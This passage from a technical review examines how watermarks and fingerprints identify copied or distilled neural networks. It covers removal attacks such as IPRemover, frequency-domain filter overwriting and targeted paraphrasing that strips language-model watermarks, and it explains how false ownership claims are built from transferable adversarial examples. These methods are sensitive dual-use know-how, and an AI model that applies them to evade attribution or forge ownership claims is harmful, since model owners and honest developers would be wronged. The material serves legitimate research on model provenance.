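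$$\text{target} = \epsilon v + (1-\epsilon)q$$

Here ε is a mixing weight, not the size of an alteration. The vector q is the new network's top prediction after label smoothing, and mixing it in dilutes the information in the source model's scores about wrong classes.

Their most detailed test uses MetaFinger, a fingerprint made of noisy images that only the source model and its copies should classify correctly. Independent models set the threshold at 62%:

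| How the attacker made the copy | Accuracy | Fingerprint retained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation on traffic-sign images | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Ordinary distillation on CIFAR-100 images | 89.4% | 98.7% |
| IPRemover, no real images | 83.0% | 44.3% |
| IPRemover with 1% of the labelled training data | 84.6% | 39.7% |
| IPRemover with 5% of the labelled training data | 87.4% | 33.0% |

The first two rows are further evidence that a fingerprint can survive ordinary distillation, even when the attacker's images belong to a different task. The source model had 90.9% accuracy, so the version without real images lost almost eight points. In the other tests without real images, the loss was about 6 to 10 points. All of these losses exceed the limit for a useful copy used in the comparison of eleven watermarks. With 5% of the labelled data, the loss was 3.5 points, which is within that limit.

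The thresholds for other fingerprints are uncertain because they are based on only two independent models. For IPGuard on traffic signs, copies matched 6% of the points and the threshold was 3%, so the test detected them. Zong and colleagues argue that such a low threshold would be unreliable and would rise with more reference models. They may be right, but the thresholds that their attack did evade are doubtful for the same reason.

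They also argue that an owner could not accuse someone who trained a model only on the generated pictures, since that model would have learned from "legal" data. Under the definition of a link, however, the new model is still linked to the source model, because the source model generated the pictures it learned from.

*Rethinking Removal Attack and Fingerprinting Defense for Model Intellectual Property Protection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that requires no images or training. The attacker applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a block of numbers as a sum of waves, to the filters in the network's early layers. Low frequencies describe a filter's broad pattern and high frequencies its fine detail. The attacker overwrites the highest third of the frequencies with a constant and reverses the transform. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy fell only from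 88.33% to 87.61%, while the share of IPGuard's points that matched fell from 100% to 39.1%. The match rates of three other fingerprints fell to between 45% and 52%.

Whether 39.1% counts as removal depends on how reference models score, which the study does not report for IPGuard. In Yao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, reference models matched about 1% of the points, and even the generous threshold was 25%. By that standard, an owner would still recognise the altered copy. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks, but a large fall in retention does not by itself break the link.

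None of these three groups tested conferrable examples. RemovalNet deliberately moves the decision boundary, so it might defeat them too. But the owner selects conferrable examples for their ability to survive in many different networks, which is not how IPGuard selects its points.

### Defences proposed in reply

Yao and colleagues tried one countermeasure to their own attack. They compared how well two models resist adversarial examples. Under one common method, the source model classified 50.1% of adversarial examples correctly, RemovalNet's copy 42.2% and independent reference models 41.9%. The copy differed from the source model about as much as the independent models did, so the comparison could not identify it as a copy.

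The frequency study includes a defence based on the same transform. The owner takes the low and middle frequencies of an early layer, multiplies them by a random matrix derived from the owner's identity, and registers the result with a trusted third party. After pruning, fine-tuning or the frequency attack, copies were over 97% similar to the registered fingerprint, while independent models scored 2.5% and 6.3%. Overwriting random frequencies until similarity fell below 50% reduced accuracy to 31.7%.

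This defence does not protect against distillation. The verifier needs the suspect model's weights, and a student with fresh weights should score about as low as an independent model. Zhang and colleagues exclude attackers who train a new model because they say this takes too much computation. A thief who keeps the weights could also reorder the filters, which would not change the network's answers but would scramble a fingerprint that lists the filters in order. The study did not test this attack. A verifier might be able to match the filters up again, since each one would still be recognisable.

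*NaturalFinger* (Yang and Lai, 2023) aims to withstand adversarial training instead. It uses an image generator, rather than altered photographs, to find natural-looking pictures that surrogates and reference models classify differently. One example is a green bird that surrogates label a bird and reference models label a frog. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small alterations, so it should have less effect on pictures that contain none. Natural pictures also make it harder for a thief to recognise the owner's queries and refuse to answer them.

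NaturalFinger was tested on 154 CIFAR-10 models, 63 of them derived from the source model and 91 not. Performance was measured by ARUC. To compute it, the share of derived models caught and the share of other models cleared are plotted as two curves for thresholds from 0 to 1, and ARUC is the area that lies under both. NaturalFinger scored 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the best of three earlier methods. After adversarial training, IPGuard's matches fell to zero, while NaturalFinger's declined only slightly.

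But the attacker in this test fine-tuned the source model on adversarial examples, the weaker procedure behind the 2020 preprint's mistaken conclusion, so the test doesn't show whether the fingerprint would survive adversarial training from scratch. The benchmark also trained its surrogates and its other models on separate halves of the data, which makes false links less likely than they would be between two companies' models trained on the same public dataset. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) reported a method that separated copies from independent models better than earlier fingerprints after distillation, after adversarial training, and after pruning followed by distillation.

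### Wrongful links

Reference models gave the expected answer to more than half of the conferrable examples for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.025, although random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Lukas and colleagues found that this is partly because the expected answer is usually a class similar to the true one, such as "dog" for a cat or "truck" for an automobile. A model that misclassifies an altered cat is much more likely to answer "dog" than "ship", so in many cases it effectively chooses between two answers. Models trained on the same dataset also tend to share weaknesses.

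On ImageNet32 with 100 classes, five reference models matched between 34% and 61% of the fingerprint. The least accurate model matched the least, and the most accurate, which was more accurate than the source model, matched the most. Five models with different architectures can't establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, an honest competitor with a more accurate model is the most likely to be falsely accused.

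The accuser may also be dishonest. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how such an accuser could win a dispute over a model that nobody copied. In the paper's setting, the accuser must register secret inputs and their expected answers before bringing a claim to a judge. The registration uses a timestamped cryptographic commitment, which fixes the contents without revealing them. The judge checks that the registration is genuine and early enough, that the accuser's model gives the expected answers, and that the suspect model gives enough of them.

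The timestamp stops an accuser from studying a rival's model and then inventing a fingerprint to fit it, but an accuser can still cheat by preparing in advance. The accuser makes adversarial examples that transfer as widely as possible and registers those. When an independent developer later releases a model for the same task, the model makes the registered errors, and every check passes. The accuser needs data similar to the developer's but no knowledge of the developer's model, which may not exist yet. An honest owner would use the conferrability score to discard examples that fool reference models. The accuser collects those examples instead, and the judge sees only the finished list, not how it was chosen.

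Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes and attacked five, including Adi and colleagues' trigger sets, entangled watermarks, DAWN and conferrable examples. They report that false ownership claims succeeded against all five in realistic configurations, on models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and on Amazon's commercial Rekognition service.

How easily a false claim succeeds depends on the threshold, and the study describes three ways of setting one. The ImageNet32 results for conferrable examples show how far apart they can be. There, the five reference models scored 34%, 47%, 47%, 50% and 61%, and five retrained surrogates scored 76%, 90%, 97%, 97% and 99%:

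| How the judge sets the threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Highest score of any independent model | 61% |
| Average over independent and extracted models | about 70% |
| Lowest score of any extracted model | 76% |

Liu and colleagues consider the average the most sensible threshold in practice. A higher threshold makes false claims harder, but it also lets a thief escape by lowering retention only a little. The judge has to set the threshold before any claim arrives, using its own models and inputs, so a dishonest accuser's inputs can score much higher on independent models than the judge's inputs did.

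This also undermines the binomial calculation for trigger sets, which assumes random labels. An accuser who chooses inputs and labels together can make chance matches much more likely. For a watermark, a trusted third party could restore the assumption by drawing the labels at random before the owner trains the model on them. This wouldn't work for a fingerprint, because its expected answers must be ones the source model already gives. The judge would instead have to test the submitted inputs on several independently trained models and reject any that those models also misclassify. That would expose widely transferable examples, but someone would have to train the models for every kind of task in dispute.

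*FIT-Print* (2025) found that false claims also work against three fingerprinting methods that compare two models' outputs on chosen test inputs. It proposes comparing the suspect model's outputs with a specified target instead of the source model's outputs. This gives a dishonest accuser less freedom to choose answers that independent models already share. Developers can also protect themselves with adversarial training, because a model that resists transferred examples will not make the errors an accuser has registered. But a thief can use the same training to remove a conferrable fingerprint, so a low score after adversarial training does not show whether the developer was honest.

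## Whether marks planted in a language model pass to models trained on its text

The owner of a language model can mark its replies through the choice of words without giving wrong answers, because a reply runs to hundreds of words and at many points several would do equally well. A classifier replies with one label, so its owner has to falsify some replies to mark them, as DAWN does.

A watermark in ordinary text, unlike a trigger set, is present in nearly every reply the copyist collects, so we can no longer use the data-processing argument to predict that distillation will remove it. The student learns to predict the teacher's text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in doing so learns the teacher's habits of word choice. Experiments are needed to show whether it learns a planted habit strongly enough for a test to detect.

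### Green words and the z-test

A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, turns the logits into probabilities and draws the next token at random. In a 2023 scheme by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a random split of the vocabulary into a green part, with a share γ of all tokens, and a red part. Before each draw, the scheme adds a constant δ to the logits of the green tokens.

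The watermark mainly affects text where more than one word is likely. When the only candidates are one green word and one red word, δ = 2 raises the green word's probability from 50% to 88%, but a green word that starts at 1% rises only to about 7%.

SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind, draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and compares them in pairs, using secret scores of 0 or 1 to decide each round. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of this method for future Claude models, adopted to comply with the EU's AI Act. The method changes only the source of the randomness, so the model's word probabilities stay the same when averaged over all keys. But the owner uses only one key, so the same preceding words always favour the same candidates, and a student model could learn that preference.

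To test a text of T tokens for a green-list watermark, the verifier uses the key to count the green tokens, N, and computes

$$z = \frac{N - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

The calculation is the same as for a trigger set, with tokens in place of images. Suppose the verifier scores 10,000 tokens from a suspect model, half of the vocabulary is green, and 52% of the tokens are green. The expected count is 5,000, the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 10,000) = 50, and z = (5,200 − 5,000)/50 = 4. An unrelated model would score that high about once in 32,000 tests.

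A reader could never notice an excess of two percentage points, and a verifier could not detect it in a short text either. Over 1,000 tokens, the same 52% gives z = 1.26, which one unrelated model in ten would reach. Since z grows with the square root of T, a verifier who can keep querying the suspect model can detect a very faint preference. An excess of one point reaches z = 4 after 40,000 tokens.

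The formula assumes that every token is an independent trial, which is false for repeated passages. The same preceding tokens always give the same green list, so repeating a phrase adds no new trials. For example, a model with no link to the watermarked one might use a stock phrase 400 times in 10,000 tokens, always ending in the same word. If that word is green, it contributes 400 green tokens, and the other 9,600 tokens contribute about 4,800. The total is about 5,200, which gives a z of about 4. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* therefore counts each distinct sequence only once, however many replies contain it.

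### What a student inherits

The first work on this question, *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023), showed that a student model can learn to generate watermarked text by itself, without a special sampling algorithm. This could help the makers of open models, but also anyone trying to forge another company's watermark. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues turned the effect, first studied for other purposes, into a test for distillation in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). They called a watermark radioactive if a model trained on marked text shows a detectable trace of it. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported a p-value (the probability that an unmarked model would score at least as high) below 10⁻³⁰, even when the test prompts differed from the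 training data.

How much a student inherits depends heavily on how many preceding tokens determine the green list. Pan and colleagues had GLM-4-9b-chat, an open model, write 200,000 watermarked question-and-answer pairs and trained Llama-7b on them. They then scored the student's own text, a million tokens at a time:

| Preceding tokens that determine the preference | Median p-value, green list | Median p-value, SynthID-Text |
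|---|---|---|
| None (one fixed preference) | below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ |
| One | below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ |
| Two | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| Three | 0.14 | 0.64 |

The student has to learn a separate preference for each context. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 possible one-token contexts but 2.5 billion two-token contexts, most of which never occur in the training text. Pan and colleagues found that students learned the preferences for common contexts but almost none of those for rare ones.

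Anthropic explains that in the watermark now used in Claude's text, the key and "a few words that come before" determine each choice of word, but it does not give the number of preceding words. If the number is three or more, the test would classify a student like the one in this experiment as unmarked. The watermark is also sparse in code and factual passages, where there is little choice of words, and code is among the things a competitor would most like to copy. Anthropic presents the watermark as a way to recognise Claude's text, and its explanation does not mention distillation.

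A verifier with better access can detect weaker traces of a watermark. *TextSeal* (2026) trains student models on a teacher's worked solutions, then feeds each student the same solutions and records the student's most probable token at each step. Three watermarks were detected in the students, with scores far beyond the significance threshold. The test requires the training text and access to the suspect model's token predictions. A provider investigating a rival's closed service may have the text in its logs, but it can't be sure of having either.

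The watermark does not noticeably reduce the copy's performance. *Watermark Basins* (2026) distilled a 14-billion-parameter model into 3-billion-parameter students, with and without the *TextSeal* watermark. On two mathematics tests, 100 students trained on watermarked solutions averaged about the same as a student trained on unmarked ones, and all scored well above the undistilled model. Someone copying a model therefore could not tell from the student's performance that the watermark was there.

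A student model may pick up a mark without seeing the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only gives numerical scores to the student's own answers, and the student is trained to get high scores. Slightly biased scores led students to adopt a mark in the form of their answers and in how they solved problems. The mark remained detectable after further training, though targeted removal reduced it more than further training did.

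### Choosing words that a student will learn

The ordinary green-list watermark raises the score of every green token equally, whether or not a student is likely to learn from it. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) choose the increases so that training on the text raises the student's preference for green tokens as much as possible. The owner doesn't know which model the student will be, so a small open model serves as a proxy.

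Let q_t be the proxy's probability for token t, S the green list and L the total probability of the green tokens. A training step on token t moves the weights in the direction that raises log q_t. Its effect on L is therefore proportional to the product of two gradients, ∇log q_t · ∇L. Computing this for every token would take too long. If all directions in the space of logits matter equally, it reduces, apart from a constant, to

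$$\Delta_t = q_t\,\big(\mathbf{1}[t \in S] - L\big)$$

and the program adds a multiple of Δ_t to the teacher's logit. For example, suppose the proxy gives "so" a probability of 0.6, "thus" 0.3 and "ergo" 0.001, and that "so" and "ergo" are the only green words. Then L = 0.601, and Δ is 0.24 for "so", −0.18 for "thus" and 0.0004 for "ergo". The ordinary watermark would push "ergo" as hard as "so", which makes the text stranger and teaches the student little.

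The experimenters used a teacher with 7 billion parameters to solve 7,473 school mathematics problems and trained students with 3 billion parameters on the solutions. They trained 100 students on marked text for each method and 100 on unmarked text. In the hardest setting, the student came from a different model family than the proxy, the verifier could only sample the student's words, and the student had not trained on the test texts. At a threshold that flagged none of the unmarked students, the new method detected 55% of the marked ones and the ordinary green list detected 24%.

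Zero false alarms among 100 students is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3%. The theory allows a stricter guarantee because the p-value comes from Hoeffding's inequality, p ≤ exp(−2n(g − γ)²), where g is the green share over n distinct contexts. For the example of 52% in 10,000 tokens, this bound is about 1 in 3,000, compared with 1 in 32,000 from the z-test, but it needs no normal approximation.

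Even so, at 55%, the owner would miss almost half of the copies, despite using a strong mark. Teachers marked this strongly solved 67% of the problems with the new method and 66% with the ordinary one, compared with about 80% for both methods at weaker settings. Few paying customers would accept such a loss of accuracy. The test texts also came from the same problems as the training text, with new random draws, so the verifier knew what the copyist had asked.

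The two studies largely agree, although these detection rates look poor beside the p-values in Pan and colleagues' experiment. Xu, Robey and colleagues trained their student models on 7,473 solutions, compared with Pan and colleagues' 200,000 replies, and used the two preceding tokens to determine the green list. In that setting, Pan and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of tokens for a clear result.

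A provider could spare its ordinary customers the watermark by marking only replies to accounts it suspects of copying. The copyist's training data would then mix marked and unmarked text, and both methods became weaker as the marked share fell. But a positive result would be easier to interpret. The test shows that marked text reached the student's training data, not how it got there. If a provider marks everything its model writes, some of that text will end up on public web pages, and a developer who trains on those pages may pick up a trace of the watermark without querying the service. That explanation is much less plausible if the provider uses a separate key for the suspected account.

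### A mark in a few experts

A watermark applied while sampling tokens is useless once someone steals the weights, because the thief can sample without it. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) puts the watermark into the weights of a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. The owner secretly picks three experts in three late layers and trains them to favour a fixed quarter of the vocabulary, called the green tokens. To test a text, the owner runs it through the marked model, finds which tokens pass through the chosen experts, and counts the green tokens that follow them.

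A fixed green list creates a problem that changing lists average out. If "the" is green, every English text will look marked. The test therefore compares the count with what the unmarked model would have produced. With μ_t for the unmarked model's total probability of green words at position t, and H for the count of green words, the score is

$$Z = \frac{H - \sum_t \mu_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t \mu_t(1-\mu_t)}}$$

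The choice of innocent texts for setting the threshold mattered here as much as the choice of reference models does for classifiers. For OLMoE, a threshold that wrongly flagged about 0.9% of the unmarked model's texts flagged 4.7% of texts written by people. So te Lintelo and colleagues used the strictest threshold that any of four kinds of text required: texts from the unmarked model, from people, from another model family and from a harmlessly fine-tuned version.

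The distillation experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a marked teacher's continuations of 40,000 short passages, each continuation 512 tokens long. This student has no experts, but the test for the mark still flagged 79.2% of its texts when the teacher was OLMoE and 81.1% when it was DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For control students, distilled from the unmarked teachers on the same passages, it flagged 1.4% and 1.3%. The distilled students were 2.4 and 3.1 percentage points less accurate than their teachers, so they would count as useful copies by the standard used in the comparison of eleven watermarks.

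These percentages are for single texts, and an owner can judge a student much more accurately by testing many. If the owner collects 20 texts and declares a link when the test flags at least three, a control student with 1.4% of its texts flagged would be wrongly linked about 0.3% of the time, while a student with 79% flagged would almost always be linked. This calculation assumes independent errors, but texts by one model share its vocabulary, so the true false-alarm rate is probably higher.

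Pan and colleagues' results suggest that the students inherited so much of the mark because it used a fixed green list, the easiest kind to inherit, and because they trained on about 20 million tokens of marked text. The thief in this scenario has the weights, but the distillation used only the model's text, so a customer who trained a model on as much text from a service would presumably copy the mark too.

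### A habit of phrasing

*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) plants a preference for certain sentence structures instead of words. Its method, PROSE, trains a model to end its answers in one subject with a sentence that follows one of a few secret patterns. In mathematics, one pattern covers both "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42" and "The result comes to 42 after the values are added". The verifier asks 100 new questions in that subject, and an automated judge counts the answers that fit a pattern.

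Three unmarked models gave no matches in 100 answers each. Sun and colleagues still allow for an error rate of 2.95% per answer, the upper 95% confidence limit for zero in 100, and then use Hoeffding's inequality to keep the risk of a false accusation below one in a thousand:

$$100 \times 0.0295 + \sqrt{\tfrac{100}{2}\ln 1000} \approx 21.5$$

The threshold is therefore 22 matches. The marked model was distilled into a student, Qwen2.5-3B, using 1,000 replies, and the number that answered mathematics questions was varied. When none did, the test did not detect the student, as the data-processing argument predicts. When 50 did, the student used a secret pattern in 57 of 100 answers, and with more mathematics replies this count levelled off at around 90.

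Perhaps 50 examples were enough because the mark is a single broad habit, similar to the preference for cats in the subliminal learning experiments. But such a regular habit is also easy to remove deliberately. A copyist could keep only the calculation and the final number, discarding the sentence that carries the mark. Sun and colleagues leave open how well PROSE would work against someone who had identified the patterns. The threshold is also based on three unmarked models from two families. Since the patterns are ordinary English, another developer's model might end its answers in one of these ways without having been trained on marked text.

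### The cost in text quality

An owner can always make a mark easier to inherit by making it stronger, and the price is worse text. Common benchmarks can hide that price. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* re-examines a method by Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in which the owner trains a green-list preference into the weights for one subject or language only. With δ = 4 and French as the secret domain, the marked Llama-3.1-8B scored 61% on French multiple-choice and similar questions, compared with 64% before. For stories, the damage was much larger:

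| Measure on French story prompts | Unmarked model | Marked model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 4.63 | 28.27 |
| Quality out of 10, as judged by GPT-5 | 7.76 | 3.73 |

Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. A value of 4.63 means that, on average, the next token was as hard to predict as a choice among 4.63 equally probable ones. When weakened to δ = 2, the mark was still detectable but also still more than doubled the perplexity. At δ = 1, the test failed to detect it.

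The paper's remedy is to favour a green token only if it is nearly as probable as the model's first choice. This marks fewer tokens, but a verifier can compensate by asking more questions, which someone examining a single suspicious essay can't do. At two settings, marking these near-ties raised perplexity by 2% and 4%, while an equally strong mark on randomly chosen green tokens raised it by 11% and 25%. Antidistillation fingerprinting favours probable tokens for a different reason, which is that students learn more from them. Preserving text quality therefore doesn't conflict here with passing the mark to students.

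The owner plants the mark by distilling a watermarked teacher into the model. The paper tests whether the mark survives pruning, fine-tuning and other changes to that model, but not whether it survives when an outsider distils the marked model into a new one.

### Rewriting the training text

A copyist can rewrite the teacher's replies before training on them. Pan and colleagues compared three countermeasures. The first is ordinary paraphrasing by another model. The second is paraphrasing that deliberately avoids the words the watermark seems to favour, and the third leaves the training text alone and suppresses the inherited preference in the finished student. These are the median p-values for Llama-7b, at the largest amount of text they scored:

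| Watermark and preceding tokens | Tokens scored | No countermeasure | Ordinary paraphrase | Targeted paraphrase | Suppression in the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, none | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 0.00001 | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| Green list, one | 30,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 0.0000001 | 0.74 | 0.012 |
| Green list, two | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| SynthID-Text, none | 3,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
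| SynthID-Text, one | 30,000 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.044 |

Ordinary paraphrasing hides the weaker marks but leaves strong ones detectable. Targeted paraphrasing removes the strong marks too, and the p-values show no sign of falling as the verifier scores more text.

Both kinds of paraphrasing removed much of the benefit of distillation. On MT-Bench, a test of written answers scored out of 10, training on the teacher's text raised the student's score from 2.64 to between 3.86 and 4.24. Students trained on ordinary paraphrases kept between 16% and 56% of that gain. Those trained on targeted paraphrases kept at most 27%, and one scored lower than before training. The paraphrasing model dates from 2023, and a current one would probably do less damage.

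Suppression in the student hardly affected its scores. Pan and colleagues' figures for the green list cast doubt on their conclusion that it also eliminates the watermark thoroughly. With no preceding tokens, the p-value after suppression was 0.082 for 1,000 tokens, 0.027 for 2,000 and 0.012 for 3,000. These correspond to z-scores of about 1.4, 1.9 and 2.3, which grow roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, as they would if a small preference remained. If this growth continued, the student would reach z = 4 at about 9,500 tokens, or some fifty replies of 200 tokens each. The figures with one preceding token follow the same pattern and would reach z = 4 at about 96,000 tokens. An owner would miss these students at the token counts in the table but would probably detect them by continuing to query.

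The owner still has to choose how many preceding tokens the green list depends on. Using few makes the list easy for a student model to learn, but also easy for a copyist to infer from the text and counteract. Using many makes the list hard to infer, but the student won't inherit it.

Filtering the replies is less promising for the copyist than rewriting them, because a text watermark is spread over the whole collection and discarding a small part won't remove it. Filtering for quality doesn't help either. *TextSeal* dropped every problem that the student could already solve, and the watermark still passed to the student.

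Mixing text from several teachers weakens each mark, even without a deliberate attack. When Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from a green-list teacher and a SynthID-Text teacher, the p-value rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹ for the green-list mark and from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003 for the SynthID-Text mark. When two teachers used exactly opposite green lists, the marks cancelled out. With more teachers using random keys, detection became steadily harder, while the student's quality stayed about the same. Several large providers are now introducing their own watermarks under the EU rules, so a developer who trains on text from many of them may produce a model with many marks, all of them faint.

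### Secret questions and answers

Many fingerprints planted in language models are trigger sets made of secret questions and fixed answers. Sun and colleagues tested four such methods alongside PROSE, with Qwen2.5-3B as the marked model. Instructional Fingerprinting trains the model to give the same answer to eight secret prompts. Chain & Hash uses ten questions and picks each answer with a cryptographic function, and Scalable Fingerprinting uses 1,024 questions with improbable answers. CTCC trains the model to respond to a particular relation between successive turns of a conversation, such as a contradiction. Sun and colleagues also tested Gloaguen and colleagues' green-list method, with mathematics as its secret domain.

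| Method | Detected after fine-tuning on four datasets | Detected after distillation with seven mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 3 of 4 | 0 of 7 |
| Chain & Hash | 2 of 4 | 0 of 7 |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | 0 of 4 | 0 of 7 |
| CTCC | 4 of 4 | 0 of 7 |
| Green list in mathematics | 1 of 4 | 0 of 7 |
| PROSE | 4 of 4 | 6 of 7 |

The CTCC mark survived all four rounds of fine-tuning but none of the distillations, so surviving fine-tuning does not predict whether a mark will survive distillation. As with trigger sets for classifiers, the ordinary questions used for distillation never trigger the secret answers, so the new model does not learn them.

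That explanation doesn't cover the green list, which was present in the teacher's answers to mathematics questions. A likelier reason is the small amount of training text. The students learned from 1,000 replies in all, a small fraction of what te Lintelo and colleagues used. A faint preference spread over many words takes more text to learn than a fixed way of ending an answer. The test therefore doesn't show that this watermark would fail against a copyist who collects millions of words.

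ForgetMark, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ForgetMark*, reverses the usual design. The owner picks 100 questions that the model answers confidently and trains it to stop giving those answers. A suspect model that also fails to give them counts as a copy. The mark was still fully detectable when the experimenters averaged the model's weights half and half with those of another version. Under further fine-tuning the lost answers gradually came back:

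| Fine-tuning steps | Answers still suppressed, by probability | Answers still suppressed, by wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 82% |
| 5,000 | 61% | 55% |
| 20,000 | 23% | 18% |

Xu, Zhang and colleagues did not test ForgetMark against distillation, and there is little reason to expect the mark to pass to a student model. If the copyist never asks the 100 questions, the student isn't trained to forget the answers, and a student built on another base model may already be able to give them. ForgetMark also risks false accusations in a way that planted answers do not, because a model can fail to give an answer simply because it never learned it. They reduce this risk by choosing questions that ordinary models answer confidently, and report almost no false alarms on unmarked models. But an unrelated model, LLaMA3-8B, gave the expected answers an average probability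 of 0.38, compared with 0.66 for the model the owner meant to mark, and a smaller or more specialised model would probably be able to give fewer of them.

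## Identifying a model's teacher when no mark was planted

A language model can derive from another through its weights or through the text it trained on, and some derive from others in both ways. To make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek took the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and trained them further on text written by its own larger model, R1. The result is linked to Llama by its weights and to R1 by its training text, and a test that finds one link can miss the other.

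### Modified copies of the weights

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, and this leaves a characteristic direction in its internal activations. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use that direction as a fingerprint. The verifier needs white-box access and proceeds in four steps:

1. Give the model about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts. At each layer, record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. This is the list of numbers that the layer passes on, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B.
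2. At each layer, average the hidden states for the harmful prompts (μₕ) and for the harmless ones (μₛ), and take the direction from one average to the other, r = (μₕ − μₛ)/‖μₕ − μₛ‖.
3. Average these directions over the middle 90% of the layers and rescale the result to length one.
4. Compare two models by the cosine of the angle between their results, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

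| Models compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Base model and a version with less precise weights | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Base model and a version with a small trained add-on | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Base model and a fine-tuned version | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Base model and a merger with another model | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Versions altered to stop refusing | 0.47 and 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and four other Llama derivatives | 0.53 to 0.63 |
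| Eight independently trained models | at most 0.03 |

Xu and Sheng also collected 76 popular derivatives of six model families published on Hugging Face, and the fingerprint matched all of them to the right family. A threshold of 0.2 would have correctly classified all 28 pairs of independent models as unrelated. False positives should be rare because independent training arranges a network's internal features in an arbitrary order, so the 17th number in one model's hidden state has no relation to the 17th in another's. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, roughly what the independent models showed.

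For the same reason, the fingerprint can't detect a student with fresh weights. Even a student that copied all its teacher's refusals would arrange its features differently and should score near zero. The similarity of 0.53 to 0.63 for DeepSeek's model doesn't contradict this, because it was measured against Llama, the source of the model's weights. Xu and Sheng did not compare the model with R1. Reordering a stolen network's features, a known attack on watermarks in the weights, should also bring the cosine similarity close to zero.

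The test in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the reordering problem by recording only lengths. At each layer it measures how much the layer changes the hidden state relative to the state's size, how this differs from the previous layer, and how far the state has moved from its starting point. On models from seven families, with a threshold of 0.5, the test correctly classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. The unrelated pairs are far from independent, since they all come from the same seven families.

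Three rival methods, which compare hidden states directly, correctly identified only 0%, 2.1% and 28.6% of the unrelated pairs as unrelated. One reason is a biased measure of similarity. With 200 prompts and 8,192 numbers per hidden state, it gave two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976, while a corrected version gave 0.001. But even with the correction, seven unrelated models had an average similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.46 when the experimenters replaced their weights with random ones. Training evidently makes even unrelated models represent text in similar ways, so similar hidden states alone are poor evidence that one model was derived from another.

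The lengths that Tang, Wu and colleagues record can be compared even between models with unrelated weights, so a distilled student could in principle match its teacher. But they expect derived models to match because such models are "modified from their source models rather than trained independently from scratch", which is not true of a student with fresh weights. Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested four other internal fingerprints on 64 distilled students that answer questions about images, and these did no better than guessing (AUC between 0.49 and 0.51). The students started from existing public models, though not from their teachers' weights.

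### Comparing a model with its earlier checkpoint

To find a teacher, a verifier has to look for what the student learned from the teacher's text. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, do this with the help of an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the suspect model from before the suspected distillation. They have each candidate teacher answer the same public questions and measure how well the suspect and the checkpoint predict each answer. The loss ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower loss means better prediction. For an answer y to a question x, the score is

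$$f = \ell_{\text{checkpoint}}(x,y) - \ell_{\text{suspect}}(x,y)$$

and the candidate with the highest average score is the likeliest teacher.

Suppose candidate A produces predictable text, on which the suspect has a loss of 0.6 and the checkpoint 0.7. Candidate B's text is harder to predict, with losses of 0.9 and 1.4. The method picks B because the suspect's loss is 0.5 lower than the checkpoint's on B's text, but only 0.1 lower on A's. Using the suspect's loss alone would make A look like the teacher.

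Rawat and colleagues distilled their own students so that they would know each one's true teacher. They had three teachers (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B) answer about 1,000 questions from each of two mathematics collections and trained four small models on the answers. They kept the 19 of 24 students that improved on their starting model. They then tested each student on questions from the collection it had not been trained on, and identified the right teacher among four candidates every time. Using the student's loss alone, they identified the right teacher for only two students. In one of the small models, they could detect the teacher's influence after just 32 training answers.

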